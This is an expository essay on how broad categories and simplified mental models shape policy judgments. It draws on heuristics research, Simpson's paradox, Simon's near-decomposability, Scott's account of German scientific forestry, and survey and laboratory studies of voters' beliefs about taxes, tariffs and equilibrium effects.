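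A finer set of beliefs usually makes a person more responsive to evidence, but Jakobsen proves that it doesn't always lead to better decisions. Suppose a voter should support the cap only if it has at least a 75% chance of doing good. After the middling evidence, the exact answer is 67%, so the voter should oppose the cap but instead supports it. Someone who could never move from 50% would have correctly opposed it. A person is better off in every situation only if they get the exact answer for more kinds of evidence, and having more beliefs to choose from doesn't guarantee that. Real forecasters' records are therefore needed to tell whether finer probabilities help them.

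Some experimental evidence supports jumps of this kind, but it is mixed. In *Categorization and Learning from Financial Information*, Gödker (2021) asked people to choose repeatedly between a safe bond and a stock from an unknown industry. In the basic version, the stock came from one of three industries, with a 70%, 50% or 30% chance of a good result each round. People saw the results one by one and estimated the chance of another good one. Economist Sendhil Mullainathan's theory of categorical thinking predicts that they will ignore each result until a different industry becomes the most likely, and then overreact.

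They over-reacted when the results began to suggest a good industry. With bad industries, they seemed to respond to individual results instead, which the theory does not predict. The over-reaction was associated with fewer poor investment decisions, so a distorted belief did not always lead to a bad choice.

### Can ignoring information improve a prediction?

In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue that simple rules can be more accurate than complicated ones, even when time and information are unlimited. They call these "less-is-more" effects and explain them mainly by variance.

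One of their illustrations uses London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves to random samples of 30 days and used them to predict temperatures on other days. Curves that could bend more fitted the 30 days better, but a fairly simple curve, a polynomial of degree four, predicted the other days best. Simpler curves missed the seasonal pattern, and more complicated ones fitted random variation in the sample.

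Their main evidence concerns cues, which are easily read signs people use in place of detailed information. Suppose someone has to judge which of two cities has more people. Using a rule called take-the-best, they start with the most reliable cue, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league. If only one city has a team, they pick that city. Otherwise they go on to the next cue. Using another rule, tallying, they count how many cues favour each city. Multiple regression, a standard statistical method, uses past data to estimate how much weight to give each cue.

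Gigerenzer and Brighton report a comparison of the three methods on 20 data sets, on subjects such as dropout rates in Chicago high schools. Regression fitted the known cases better than tallying did, but on average tallying and take-the-best both predicted new cases better than regression. Take-the-best looked up an average of 2.4 cues for each judgement, while the other two methods used 7.7. When the researchers asked audiences to guess the results, experienced decision-making theorists said that take-the-best would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

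Take-the-best ignores how cues overlap. Estimating the overlaps takes a lot of data, and with few cases the estimates mostly reflect chance. Gigerenzer and Brighton tested take-the-best in two artificial settings against a version that accounts for overlaps, and each version did better in one setting. They don't claim that simple rules always do better.

Beating a simple rule can take an enormous amount of data. In *Why Heuristics Work*, Gigerenzer describes a study of investors who divide their money equally among the available funds. Twelve sophisticated methods, each using ten years of data, could not consistently beat this rule. With 50 investments to choose from, the methods would have needed about 500 years of data.

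Parpart, Jones and Love, in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, accept that simple rules can beat regression. With house prices, they found that the simple rule take-the-best beat regression when there were 20 cases to learn from but lost when there were 100. They dispute the reason for such wins, however, arguing that ignoring information is never the best approach.

Their argument resembles the one for shrinkage. A prior is what someone believes before seeing the data. Ordinary regression in effect has no prior, so the data alone determine the weights. Parpart and colleagues prove that regression becomes tallying when the prior is so strong that no amount of data can make one cue count for more than another. Methods between these extremes use all the data but limit how much the data can change the weights, much as shrinkage keeps only 39% of the difference between the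 two kinds of city. On the same 20 data sets, methods in between beat tallying every time, regardless of how many cases they had to learn from.

They also found that ordinary regression beat tallying when both methods were given the direction of each cue in advance, for example that scoring more goals is a good sign for a football team. Tallying's earlier success was therefore partly due to regression getting some of the directions wrong.

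Parpart and colleagues have the stronger argument in principle. If people could do any calculation, and had a reasonable idea of how strong their prior should be, they would have no reason to discard information. But Parpart and colleagues deliberately leave limits on calculation out of their analysis. A resident with an hour a month can't run a regression with a well-chosen prior, and may have to choose between a simple rule and a complicated one that they will apply badly. Gigerenzer and Brighton's results suggest that the simple rule is often better when evidence is scarce.

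### How much evidence there is about policy

Evidence about policy is often scarce. In *Pluralistic Modeling of Complex Systems*, Helbing (2010) lists reasons why societies are harder to model than most physical systems. Societies have more variables, and measurements of them vary so much that the variation can hide any regularity. Often there is only one history to observe, and the rules may change over time. In terms of the two kinds of city, *s* is large and *n* is small. This is plainly true of a national pension reform or the response to a new disease, for which there may be only a few precedents.

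Detailed models are especially hard to use in such conditions. Helbing notes that modellers with little data have to fill the gaps with expert judgement or rules of thumb, and that small errors in these can greatly change the results.

Some policies have left much more evidence. Kholodilin counted many studies of rent control, and a government that pays vouchers to thousands of families can compare those families. For questions like these, a shortage of evidence is a poor reason to rely on one broad category.

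But the number of studies can be misleading, because their errors may not be independent. Suppose there are 50 studies of each kind of city, but each kind is concentrated in one region, so that a regional boom or slump affects many studies at once. If the errors within each region have a correlation of 0.1, the 50 studies provide only as much information as eight or nine independent ones, and pooling is again the better choice.

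Even when there is plenty of evidence, some purposes don't need the finest categories. Helbing points out that engineers forecast traffic across a large road network with models of average speed and density, but study individual cars when they design systems to assist drivers. A category that predicts well can still mislead people about what would happen if the government changed its policy.

How much the cases differ matters as much as the amount of evidence. In the New York model, the effects of rent stabilisation and vouchers on market rents differed by 10.24 percentage points in Manhattan. If *s* is again 10, combining the two policies as "government intervention" would give better predictions of Manhattan rents only for someone who had seen just one case of each. In the suburbs the effects differed by only 1.41 points, so the broad category would give better predictions until the person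 had seen about 100 cases of each.

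## When a category misleads about what a policy will do

A category can predict well while nobody interferes and still mislead someone deciding what to change. Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, give an invented example in which researchers conclude that high cholesterol causes heart disease and recommend cholesterol-lowering diets. The researchers don't know that one kind of cholesterol, LDL, causes heart disease and the other, HDL, prevents it.

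In the example, HDL and LDL are each either high or low, and total cholesterol is "medium" when one is high and the other low. The shares of people in the table follow from the assumption that 20% have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other.

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of people | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 10% |
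| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 80% |
| High | High | High | 8% | 30% |

About 61% of people with medium total cholesterol have heart disease. An insurer who knows only the total can rely on that figure as long as the mix of people stays the same. But a doctor can't use it to decide whether to raise a patient's total from low to medium, because the effect depends on how the drug does so. Raising HDL cuts the patient's risk from 40% to 10%, while raising LDL doubles it to 80%.

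Spirtes and Scheines call this kind of intervention ambiguous, because setting the total does not determine the levels of the two things that affect the heart. A randomised trial might not reveal the problem. If the trial used the drug that raises HDL, it would find a risk of 10%, and doctors could not learn of the other drug's danger from the results. Without more information, the doctor can give the whole range of possible results, estimate how likely each one is, or admit to not knowing.

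A category's ambiguity is harmless when it makes no difference to the result, so the same category can be safe for predicting one effect of an intervention but not another. In another version of the example, everyone with medium total cholesterol has a 30% chance of heart disease, whichever kind is high. But the total is a bad guide to a second disease, which affects 90% of people with high HDL and 20% of people with low HDL.

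### "More regulation" and "more spending"

"More regulation" also refers to a total, which a government could increase by making landlords fit smoke alarms or by requiring a year of paperwork before anyone can build a block of flats. If an economist found that countries with more pages of regulation grow more slowly, the page count might predict growth well in countries whose mix of rules stays the same. But the effect of repealing a hundred pages would depend on which pages the government repealed, so the page count alone wouldn't be enough to determine it.

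"More spending" doesn't specify what the government buys or how it raises the money, and the result depends on both. The vouchers in the New York model, for example, might have a different effect on average welfare if a different tax funded them.

A council that resolves to "intervene more" in housing hasn't said which policy it will adopt, and different interventions can have very different effects. In one model, rent stabilisation raises Manhattan market rents much more than vouchers do. A narrower label reduces the ambiguity but never removes it, because even a rule about smoke alarms doesn't specify the brand.

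### Simpson's paradox

Averages can also mislead when the choice is between two well-defined policies. Suppose a government runs two training schemes for jobless people, with these results:

| | Scheme A: found work | Scheme B: found work |
|---|---|---|
| Recently jobless | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Long-term jobless | 32 of 80 (40%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Everyone | 50 of 100 (50%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |

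Scheme A gets better results than scheme B among both the recently jobless and those jobless for longer, but worse results overall. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens here because most people in scheme B were recently jobless, and such people find work more easily in either scheme.

A minister who looks only at the bottom row will close scheme A. Across both schemes, 120 of 200 people found work. If all 200 went to scheme B and its success rate for each group stayed the same, only 110 would find work. If the minister closed scheme B instead, 130 would. These figures assume that the people in each group were otherwise similar, and that each scheme would work as well with more people.

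However, splitting people into finer groups can also mislead. Suppose that staff assigned people to the schemes at random, and that the table groups them by whether they finished with a driving licence. Scheme B includes driving lessons, so 80 of its 100 trainees finish with a licence, compared with 20 in scheme A. The numbers are the same as before, but now the bottom row is the right one to use and scheme B is better, because comparing only people with the same licence status leaves out the benefit of the lessons. To choose between the two analyses, the minister has to know whether the scheme affects which group a person ends up in, which the table doesn't show.

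### Three tests of a category

A category is a safe basis for choosing a policy if it passes three tests:

1. Its members respond alike to the intervention.
2. The likeness survives the change that the policy brings.
3. The differences it hides would not alter the decision.

Members of a category can respond to a policy in the same way even if they differ in other ways. In the original training example, moving from scheme B to scheme A raises anyone's chance of finding work by 10 percentage points, whether they lost their job recently or long ago. "Jobless people" is therefore a good enough category for choosing a scheme. The minister's mistake was to compare two groups with different mixes of people.

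A policy can make the members of a category less similar, even when it relies on their similarity. Suppose a city exempts landlords with fewer than five homes from a rent cap because its records show that they charge modest rents and keep the same tenants for years. A company with 200 homes could then split into 50 companies with four homes each. "Small landlord" would still be easy to define and count, but the category would now include businesses that behave like large landlords. Voters often overlook this kind of response to a policy.

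A category whose members respond differently can still be good enough for a particular decision. In the New York model, market rents in the suburbs rise by 3.21% with more rent stabilisation, 1.80% with more vouchers and 0.24% with looser zoning. A suburban tenant who opposes anything that raises market rents by more than 1% can safely group stabilisation and vouchers as "government intervention". A tenant who would accept a rise of up to 2% has to separate them, because only vouchers stay within that limit. Someone therefore has to check the separate figures to know whether the broad category is enough for a given tenant.

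### When averages can stand for their parts

In some systems, people can ignore most of the detail without first studying all of it. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Simon describes a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first the temperature varies widely from cubicle to cubicle. A few hours later, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the temperature is nearly the same throughout the building.

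Suppose a temperature difference between cubicles in the same room halves every hour, and a difference between rooms halves every two days. After six hours, a gap of 12 degrees between two cubicles has shrunk to about 0.2 degrees, while a gap of 10 degrees between two rooms is still about 9.2. From then on, one thermometer in each room is enough to track the temperature across the whole building.

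Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable. Its parts form groups, with strong links inside each group and weak links between groups. In the short run, each group behaves almost independently. In the long run, the other groups affect it only through their averages or totals. Simon took the mathematics from an earlier paper, *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (Ando and Simon, 1961), which showed that such a system behaves like a set of independent groups combined with a simpler system that has one variable for each group. This result justifies ignoring weak links when economists study one market at a time.

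The building example also shows when intervening on an average has a definite result. Over the next half hour, the effect of putting a heater in a room depends on which cubicle it is in, but by tomorrow it depends only on the amount of heat.

The cubicles in a room reach similar temperatures because heat flows easily between them. Rents for similar flats in one neighbourhood may converge in much the same way, since a tenant who finds one landlord too expensive can try another. No such process makes the effects of vouchers converge with those of rent caps. People group those policies because both involve the government, so near-decomposability does not justify averaging their effects.

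The strength of the links between groups also matters. Someone who studies housing without migration assumes the two are only weakly linked. In the New York model, the link is strong enough that migration cancels out the average gain from vouchers.

Simon thought that nearly decomposable systems were common in nature and society. He made a partial exception for consumer spending, which has strong links to most other parts of the economy. He also suggested that we might largely fail to observe or understand complex systems without this structure. If so, the systems people understand are a biased sample, and success with them doesn't show that the next policy problem can be divided into parts as neatly.

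### How goals set the level of detail

Whether a difference hidden by a broad category would change a person's decision depends on what that person wants. Kinney and Lombrozo (2024), in *Tell me your (cognitive) budget, and I’ll tell you what you value*, examined whether people consider this when they describe social causes. In their theory, people are more likely to use a broad description when a more detailed one takes more effort, and less likely to use it when the information it leaves out is more valuable to them.

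They ran four experiments with 1,323 people in the United States. One scenario gave the share of pupils who passed a maths test in four kinds of school:

| | Mostly white schools | Mostly non-white schools |
|---|---|---|
| Few recent immigrants | 60% | 45% |
| Many recent immigrants | 25% | 10% |

A short summary would mention only immigration, and a longer one would also mention race. The short summary is enough for someone who considers a school adequate if 30% of pupils pass, because both kinds of school with few recent immigrants meet that standard. If the person requires 50%, they need the longer summary, because only the mostly white schools meet it.

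The first experiment used a similar table and varied how much the short summary would leave out. As the gap between the two kinds of school with few recent immigrants grew from zero to 15 percentage points, fewer people chose a simple causal diagram that omitted race. Fewer also wrote simple summaries, if the researchers counted those that mentioned race only to dismiss it as simple. Under a stricter count, this second pattern disappeared.

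The other experiments tested how summaries relate to goals. People were more likely to pick the short summary for an official report when the standard was 30% than when it was 50%. When two teachers summarised the same data, 68% of participants guessed that the teacher who gave the short summary had the lower standard. Participants who knew a teacher's standard and summary, but not the data, mostly guessed the data that the theory predicted.

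These results suggest that two people with the same facts can reasonably use different categories. People who disagree about whether "government intervention" is too crude a category may partly be disagreeing about goals. But a person's categories are weak evidence of their goals, because they may never have seen finer data. The scenarios were also simple, and most of the questions were about what fictional teachers and officials would say, so the results show little about how people choose categories in a real political argument.

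A category can mislead about causes even when the person using it has a clear goal. The figures in the first experiment were only correlations, but when participants were offered a diagram in which an unknown factor explained the whole pattern, only 11% chose it. The school figures are enough for an official to list which schools meet the standard, but a parent can't tell from them whether moving a child to one of those schools would improve the child's marks.

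### The German forest

Powerful officials can even remake the world to fit their categories. The political scientist James Scott uses German forestry as his model of how this happens in *Seeing Like a State* (1998).

German officials had good reasons to measure timber. *Contemporary research in forest history in Germany* (Kuester, 2013) describes how Carl von Carlowitz, who was responsible for mining in Saxony, argued in 1713 that people should take no more wood from a forest than grows back. He feared that Saxony had enough ore but not enough wood to smelt it. By the late eighteenth century, officials were worried about a growing shortage of wood.

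Scott describes how Johann Gottlieb Beckmann surveyed a sample plot. His assistants carried nails in five colours, one for each size of tree, and put a matching nail in every tree they passed. Beckmann could subtract the leftover nails from the number they started with to work out how many trees of each size the plot contained. Mathematicians then calculated how much saleable wood a standard tree of each size would yield. Foresters could use tables of these figures to estimate the timber in a whole forest.

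The tables left out the leaves that peasants fed to cattle, the bark they used for medicine and tanning, and most of the plants and animals. Leaving these out would rarely have changed a decision for a treasury that wanted a steady income from timber, but it mattered a great deal to peasants who depended on the rest of the forest.

Foresters then planted forests that were easier to count, clearing the undergrowth and growing straight rows of trees of the same age, often all Norway spruce. The first crop, which might take 80 years to mature, was extremely profitable. According to Scott, serious problems appeared only with the second crop. He quotes the forester Richard Plochmann, who wrote in 1968 that two or three generations of pure spruce had reduced production by 20 to 30%. The first spruces grew in soil that the old mixed forest had enriched, and their roots followed channels left by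 broadleaf trees. Later spruces had shallower roots and poorer soil, partly because spruce litter rots slowly. If Plochmann was right, the first crop was a poor guide to later ones because planting it had changed the soil.

The historical evidence for a general loss of timber is weaker than Scott implies. The forestry scientist Evans reviewed studies of successive tree crops and found few widespread declines that could be demonstrated. One of the main examples was spruce in Saxony, where a 1923 report described second and third crops growing poorly over large areas. According to a review published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, later investigations did not confirm an extensive problem, and European forests were generally growing faster than they had 50 years earlier. Pretzsch (2018) also reports faster growth of Norway spruce in Central Europe but links it to environmental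 changes. Those changes could be masking damage from repeated planting.

Scott also writes that *Waldsterben*, or "forest death", entered German to describe the worst cases. The word is better known from the 1980s alarm over acid rain, which the Goethe-Institut describes, so it is poor evidence about planting a single species.

Scott's warning that uniform forests are fragile fits recent events better. Timber-Online's *The future of the German spruce* (2025) reports that Germany's spruce stock fell by 17% between 2012 and 2022 while its pine stock grew, and links the changes to the climate. The figures don't separate pure stands from mixed ones, but they show the risk of relying on one species.

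Some foresters had objected long before. Jönsson (2024), in *Historical perspectives on forestry science and monocultures*, describes a movement of "biological" foresters that arose in German-speaking countries in the 1870s and 1880s. They feared that clear-cutting and planting a single species would exhaust the soil and reduce future yields. The Swedish scientist Henrik Hesselman, who shared their views, recommended mixed forests on many sites because he wanted as much timber as possible. Scott mentions German dissenters only in a note. A narrow goal doesn't always justify a crude category, since foresters who wanted high yields over a longer period paid attention to soil and species.

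Scott accepts that governments have to simplify, and says that simplification makes public health measures and relief for the poor possible. In his account, the worst disasters happen only when it is combined with an excessive faith in planning, an authoritarian state and a society too weak to resist that state.

The economist Suresh Naidu, in *In Praise of Blindspots*, defends simplification more strongly. He argues that any organisation that enforces even roughly impartial rules has to ignore most of the details of each case, and that citizens, officials and judges need a common language they can apply to new cases. He thinks a democratic government with a large welfare system risks corruption, capture by special interests or chaos if its rules are not comprehensible.

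A housing office might offer vouchers to every family with an income below $40,000. This rule excludes a family that earns $40,100 and has a sick child, but includes one that earns $39,900 and has rich grandparents. An official who considered everything about each family might make fairer decisions, but might also favour friends. A family that got no voucher would then find it hard to prove that the decision was unfair.

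This is a good reason to have a simple rule, but it doesn't show that income is the right measure or that $40,000 is the right limit. The office can apply the limit to everyone and still study a sample of the families it turns away, much as Hesselman studied the forest soil that the timber tables left out.

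## What people's mental models of policy contain and leave out

People who sort policies into the same categories can still have different mental models of what those policies do. Economists and psychologists have asked thousands of people what they think taxes, tariffs, interest rates and climate policies do, and have run experiments to test some of the gaps in their answers.

### How researchers measure mental models

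Researchers often represent a mental model as a causal map, a diagram in which an arrow from A to B means that changing A could change B while everything else stayed the same. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) reviews work that uses such maps.

One example is a voter who sees interest rates and prices rising together and blames the central bank for inflation. In the voter's mental model, higher interest rates raise prices. In most economists' models, prices rise first, the central bank responds by raising rates, and the higher rates then slow the rise in prices. Both models fit what the voter has seen, but they imply opposite effects of a rate cut on prices.

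These maps can't contain loops, so to include feedback a researcher has to draw each variable once for every period. Mapping the loop between taxes and migration in the New York model, for example, would require arrows from this year's tax rate to next year's population, from that population to next year's tax rate, and so on. A resident would have to follow several arrows to see why the voucher programme yields no average gain.

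People reason about causes in ways that such maps capture. For example, when they learn that an event has one plausible cause, they give less weight to other possible causes. A resident who blames a greedy landlord for a rent rise may therefore be less inclined to blame a shortage of homes as well. According to Ambuehl and colleagues, psychologists have mostly studied how people learn correct maps, while economists have mostly studied in theory what happens when people's maps are wrong and have only begun to collect evidence.

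Researchers use four main methods to find out what is in someone's mental model:

| Method | What people do | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | Explain a policy in their own words | What comes to mind unprompted | Things they know but don't mention |
| Vignette | Predict what would follow from an invented event | Whether they agree with experts | The reasoning behind a prediction |
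| Causal map | Say which of several things affect the others | How their beliefs fit together | Causes the researcher didn't list |
| Information experiment | Answer questions after some of them, chosen at random, learn something new | Whether a belief affects an opinion | Beliefs that the information doesn't change |

### Taxes, tariffs and pollution

In *Understanding Tax Policy*, Stantcheva (2020) used large surveys to ask Americans what they knew about income and estate taxes, how they thought the taxes worked and whether they supported them. Support depended most on whether people thought redistribution was beneficial and inequality unfair, and on their general view of the government. Democrats and Republicans disagreed at every step of the reasoning, but Stantcheva attributes their disagreement over policy more to these views than to their beliefs about how much taxes harm the economy.

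This limits how much a better mental model could change people's views. A Democrat and a Republican who agreed on exactly how a tax affects work and saving might still disagree about the tax. But these findings are correlations, and some people may call a tax unfair because they already oppose it.

In *The 2025 US Tariffs*, Stantcheva and Tham (2025) found more basic gaps in people's understanding of tariffs. They surveyed 1,505 Americans in four waves between April and September 2025, as the US government announced and revised large new tariffs. They asked people to define a tariff, say what the country mostly imports from China and explain what the new tariffs were for. People's views varied with their party and their beliefs about the economy. The sample matched the population on age, gender and income, but 77% of it was white, compared with 58% of the population.

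Ipsos' *Most people don’t know how tariffs work (and some even admit that)* reports that 45% of Americans chose the correct definition of a tariff from several options, 31% chose a wrong one and 23% said they didn't know. Democrats chose correctly more often than Republicans (65% compared with 35%). The correct definition also included the claims that importers pay the tax and that it often raises consumer prices. Someone who knew that a tariff is a tax on imports but believed that foreign sellers bear the cost might have rejected it, so the gap between the parties may partly reflect disagreement about the effects of tariffs.

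A person's own situation can also affect their model. In an earlier survey on trade, Stantcheva found that exposure to trade affects people's policy views directly, through self-interest, and indirectly, by changing their beliefs about how trade affects the wider economy. A worker whose factory competes with imports may oppose trade to protect their job, and may also come to believe that trade harms the country.

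Jiang, Lauletta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Support for Cost-Ineffective Environmental Policy Instruments*, studied why voters support expensive ways of cutting pollution. Suppose one power company can cut its emissions for $10 a ton and another for $50. A standard that makes each company cut 100 tons costs $6,000. A tax of $30 a ton would lead the first company to cut 200 tons, if it can, and the second to pay the tax instead. The same 200-ton cut then costs $2,000.

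Jiang and colleagues compared a representative sample of Americans with expert environmental economists. The public wanted the strongest environmental targets when the government used standards and the weakest when it taxed consumers. Unlike the experts, they believed that taxes and other market-based policies raise energy bills more than standards do. Standards also raise companies' costs, and companies pass some of these on to customers, but energy bills don't list them separately. Videos explaining these hidden costs and the cost advantage of market-based policies moved people's beliefs closer to the experts' and affected which policies they supported.

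Some of this opposition could be reasonable. In the example, the second company pays tax on emissions it doesn't cut, and it may pass that cost on to its customers as well. The government can return the money to households, but a voter who doubts that it will has a reason to prefer the standard.

People may also care little about efficiency. *Laypeople have difficulty processing efficiency when assessing environmental policies* (2025) reports six studies with 2,759 French citizens. In four, people found a policy with an altruistic motive more commendable than one with a selfish motive, even when the altruistic policy achieved little and the selfish one cut emissions dramatically. In another, they supported altruistic policies with poor results only slightly less than selfish ones with excellent results.

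### Good or bad for the economy

Andre, Pizzinelli and colleagues (2022), in *Subjective Models of the Macroeconomy*, gave about 6,500 Americans and 1,500 experts the same descriptions of unexpected events, such as a rise in oil prices, and asked them to predict the effects on inflation and unemployment. Members of the public disagreed even about the direction of the effects, and their average predictions were far from the experts'. For example, 57% of the public expected a rise in interest rates to raise inflation, whereas economists usually expect it to lower inflation.

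McMahon, Rholes and Rickards (2026), in *Teach, don't give?*, asked 1,094 Americans a similar question in October 2024. Of these, 39% expected a rise in interest rates to increase inflation, and 48% expected it to reduce inflation. The wording differed slightly from the earlier question, and some people may have learned from the sharp rate rises of the previous two years.

In the same survey, 73% correctly predicted that higher rates would slow the economy, often explaining that loans would cost households and businesses more. But many didn't apply this reasoning to inflation. A common argument was that businesses must raise prices to protect their profits when loans cost more. This argument leaves out that customers borrow and spend less when rates are high, which makes it harder for businesses to raise prices.

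People could also answer such questions by sorting events into "good for the economy" and "bad for the economy" and expecting bad events to make everything worse. They would then predict that inflation and unemployment rise and fall together, since both are bad when high. The table compares those predictions with the standard ones.

| Event | Category | Prediction from the category | Standard prediction |
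|---|---|---|---|
| Oil prices rise | Bad | Inflation up, unemployment up | Inflation up, unemployment up |
| Government spending rises | Good | Inflation down, unemployment down | Inflation up, unemployment down |
| Interest rates rise | Bad | Inflation up, unemployment up | Inflation down, unemployment up |

Sorting events into good and bad gives the right answer for oil prices but the wrong answer for inflation in the other two cases. McMahon and colleagues' participants did better where this sorting works. About half correctly predicted both effects of a change in oil or food prices, but only about a third did so for a change in government spending or taxes. McMahon and colleagues also cite earlier surveys in which people expected inflation and unemployment to move together. However, many participants saw no link between government spending and either outcome, so the sorting can explain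 only some of their mistakes.

People's models of climate policy don't fall into a few clear types. *Mental models of climate policy among the public* (2026), a study from Ireland's Economic and Social Research Institute, asked a nationally representative sample of 1,200 people how climate change, climate policy, economic growth, and health and wellbeing affect one another. Participants gave coherent answers and were confident in them. They also rated diagrams of their own answers as accurate pictures of what they thought.

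But they disagreed about most of the relationships, and statistical tests found neither a dominant model nor a clear set of rival ones. Four elements allow 12 one-way relationships, and if each can be positive, negative or absent, there are 531,441 possible maps. That helps explain why few people had the same map, but it is more surprising that the maps didn't form even loose groups. A politician who divides the public into people who think climate policy helps growth and people who think it harms growth would misjudge what many voters believe about the other relationships.

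### Do surveys create the models they report?

The people in these surveys may have had no mental model until a researcher asked for one. They might have made up an answer on the spot and then felt confident about it. Andre, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Have Economic Expectations?*, checked this by asking people for an expectation, such as next year's inflation rate, and then asking whether they'd had even a rough one before the survey.

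Among 3,017 American households, 60% said they already had an expectation about inflation, and about half had one about unemployment. Only about 35% had one about economic growth, and 30% about the Federal Reserve's main interest rate. To check the method, the researchers also asked about other topics and found that almost everyone already expected to die eventually, but few had expectations about who would win the Malaysian Super League.

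People without an earlier expectation were easier to influence. In one experiment, British households predicted the return on an investment after reading an explanation that mentioned, in passing, a return of either 2% or 20%. The higher number raised predictions by 4.9 percentage points among people with no earlier expectation and by 2.6 points among those with one. In another experiment, Americans without an earlier expectation changed their inflation forecasts more after seeing an expert's forecast, but more of the change wore off within two or three days.

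The objection is therefore partly right, and Elmendorf and colleagues also found that beliefs about new housing were weak and unstable. But Andre and colleagues asked about numbers rather than causes, and someone who has never guessed next year's inflation rate may have believed for years that more expensive loans raise prices. That argument also appeared in both the 2022 and 2024 surveys, which would be odd if people were inventing answers at random.

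Many voters also have to form an opinion on the spot when they first see a proposal on a ballot paper. A survey that makes people do the same can show which causes they think of first. It can't show what they would think after a long campaign, and small changes in wording may change the results a lot.

### Overlooking how other people will respond

People who think more expensive loans raise prices overlook how customers respond. Economists who study this kind of omission distinguish a policy's direct effect, which is what would happen if everyone kept behaving as before, from its equilibrium effect, which includes people's responses. Someone who notices only the direct effect will support policies that help at first and oppose policies that hurt at first, even when those responses reverse the result.

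This is hard to prove with real policies because experts often disagree about which is better. *The Demand for Bad Policy when Voters Underappreciate Equilibrium Effects* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster, 2016) therefore uses a game in which the better policy is clear. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and a "policy" is a tax of 1 point on cooperating and 4 points on defecting. The table shows what a player earns.

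| Player's choice | Other player's choice | Points without the tax | Points with the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 9 | 8 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 3 | 2 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 11 | 7 |
| Defect | Defect | 5 | 1 |

The tax reduces the points in every row. But without it, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other player does, so two players who think this through get 5 points each. This is the prisoner's dilemma. With the tax, a player always earns more by cooperating, so both cooperate and get 8 points each. The tax directly lowers each player's score from 5 to 1. A player then gains 1 point by switching to cooperation and 6 more when the other player switches too.

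The main experiment involved 768 students at two American universities. In most versions, students played five rounds without the tax, each with a different partner, and then voted on whether to introduce it. In a control version, a computer chose the game at random. In that version, 92% of choices were cooperative with the tax, compared with 16% without it. After the game was chosen, students across the whole experiment earned an average of 7.66 points per round with the tax and 5.91 without it. Yet 53.6% of voters chose the game without the tax.

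Their beliefs about other people explain why. Without the tax, a player who defects can expect 5 points plus 6 times the chance that the other player cooperates. With the tax, a player who cooperates can expect 2 points plus 6 times that chance. The tax is therefore worth having if it raises the chance by more than 50 percentage points. In the control version it raised cooperation by 76 percentage points, but voters who started without the tax expected an average rise of only 35. Those who expected the smallest rise were the most likely to vote against the tax.

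Students reported these beliefs after voting, so they might have chosen them to justify their votes. In a second experiment, Dal Bó and colleagues changed students' beliefs directly. Each of 192 students would play the later rounds against a computer that copied how earlier students had behaved. The researchers also fixed the students' own choices, so that they would defect without the tax and cooperate with it. Before the vote, half the students learned about earlier groups in which 50% had cooperated in each game. The other half learned about groups in which 17% had cooperated without the tax and 83% with it.

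The first half expected the tax to raise cooperation by 20 points on average, and 76% of them voted against it. The second half expected a rise of 36 points, and just under 42% voted against it. The researchers randomly assigned who saw which figures, so this is strong evidence that beliefs about other people affected the votes. Concern for the other player can't explain the result, because the other player was a computer.

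A dislike of change or of the word "tax" can't explain the votes for the prisoner's dilemma either. In one version, students started with the better game and voted on whether to leave it. The instructions called the difference between the games a subsidy and didn't mention a tax. Half the students still voted for the prisoner's dilemma.

The students saw a difference between the two games but underestimated it. Even those who voted for the prisoner's dilemma expected cooperation to be about 20 points higher in the other game. They were therefore not treating the games as a single category, which under one theory of coarse thinking would have led them to expect the same behavior in both. A cautious estimate of the difference is sensible when evidence is scarce, but these students could have worked out from the table what other players would do.

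Experience helped in a version with repeated votes, where the share voting for the prisoner's dilemma fell from 51% in the first vote to 28% in the fifth. By then, about three quarters of those still voting for it had also played the better game, and 72% of this group had seen enough cooperation there to justify changing their vote.

Voters outside the laboratory don't have a table of payoffs, and few get to try a policy five times. Dal Bó and colleagues suggest that voters may oppose lifting rent controls because they think of the immediate rise in rents but not the new homes that developers would build. Similarly, voters may expect a wider road to end traffic jams because they forget the extra drivers it will attract. These examples are plausible, but the experiment can't show how large such effects are outside the laboratory. In the New York model, more rent stabilisation raises average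 welfare even after everyone has adjusted, so voters who ignore equilibrium effects will sometimes still support a good policy.

### Designing a reform for pessimists

If voters expect too little of other people, a government could try to correct their beliefs or change the reform. In *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy*, Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti (2026) tried changing the reform in a laboratory experiment in Valencia, with 1,104 participants across all versions. They kept the same prisoner's dilemma and tax but added two reforms with a "priority" rule. Under this rule, a player who cooperates while the other defects gets a prize, and the defector pays for it.

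The table shows a player's points under each arrangement, and the share of 120 participants who voted for each reform over the prisoner's dilemma.

| Arrangement | Both cooperate | Only this player cooperates | Both defect | Votes for the reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 9 | 3 | 5 | – |
| Tax | 8 | 2 | 1 | 27.5% |
| Tax and priority | 8 | 7 | 1 | 41.7% |
| Priority only | 9 | 11 | 5 | 70% |

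All three reforms make cooperation the better choice, whatever the other player does. They differ in how many points a pessimist who expects to cooperate alone would get. Under the tax, this person gets 2 points, less than the 5 they get when both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Under the priority rule, they get 7 or 11. Once the reform is in place and both players cooperate, nobody collects the prize, so no points go towards it.

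Under the tax, participants who expected 10 percentage points more cooperation after the reform were about 9 percentage points more likely to vote for it. Under the priority rule alone, the difference was about 1 point, which could easily be chance. Most people didn't need to predict others' behavior accurately to see that the priority rule was in their interest.

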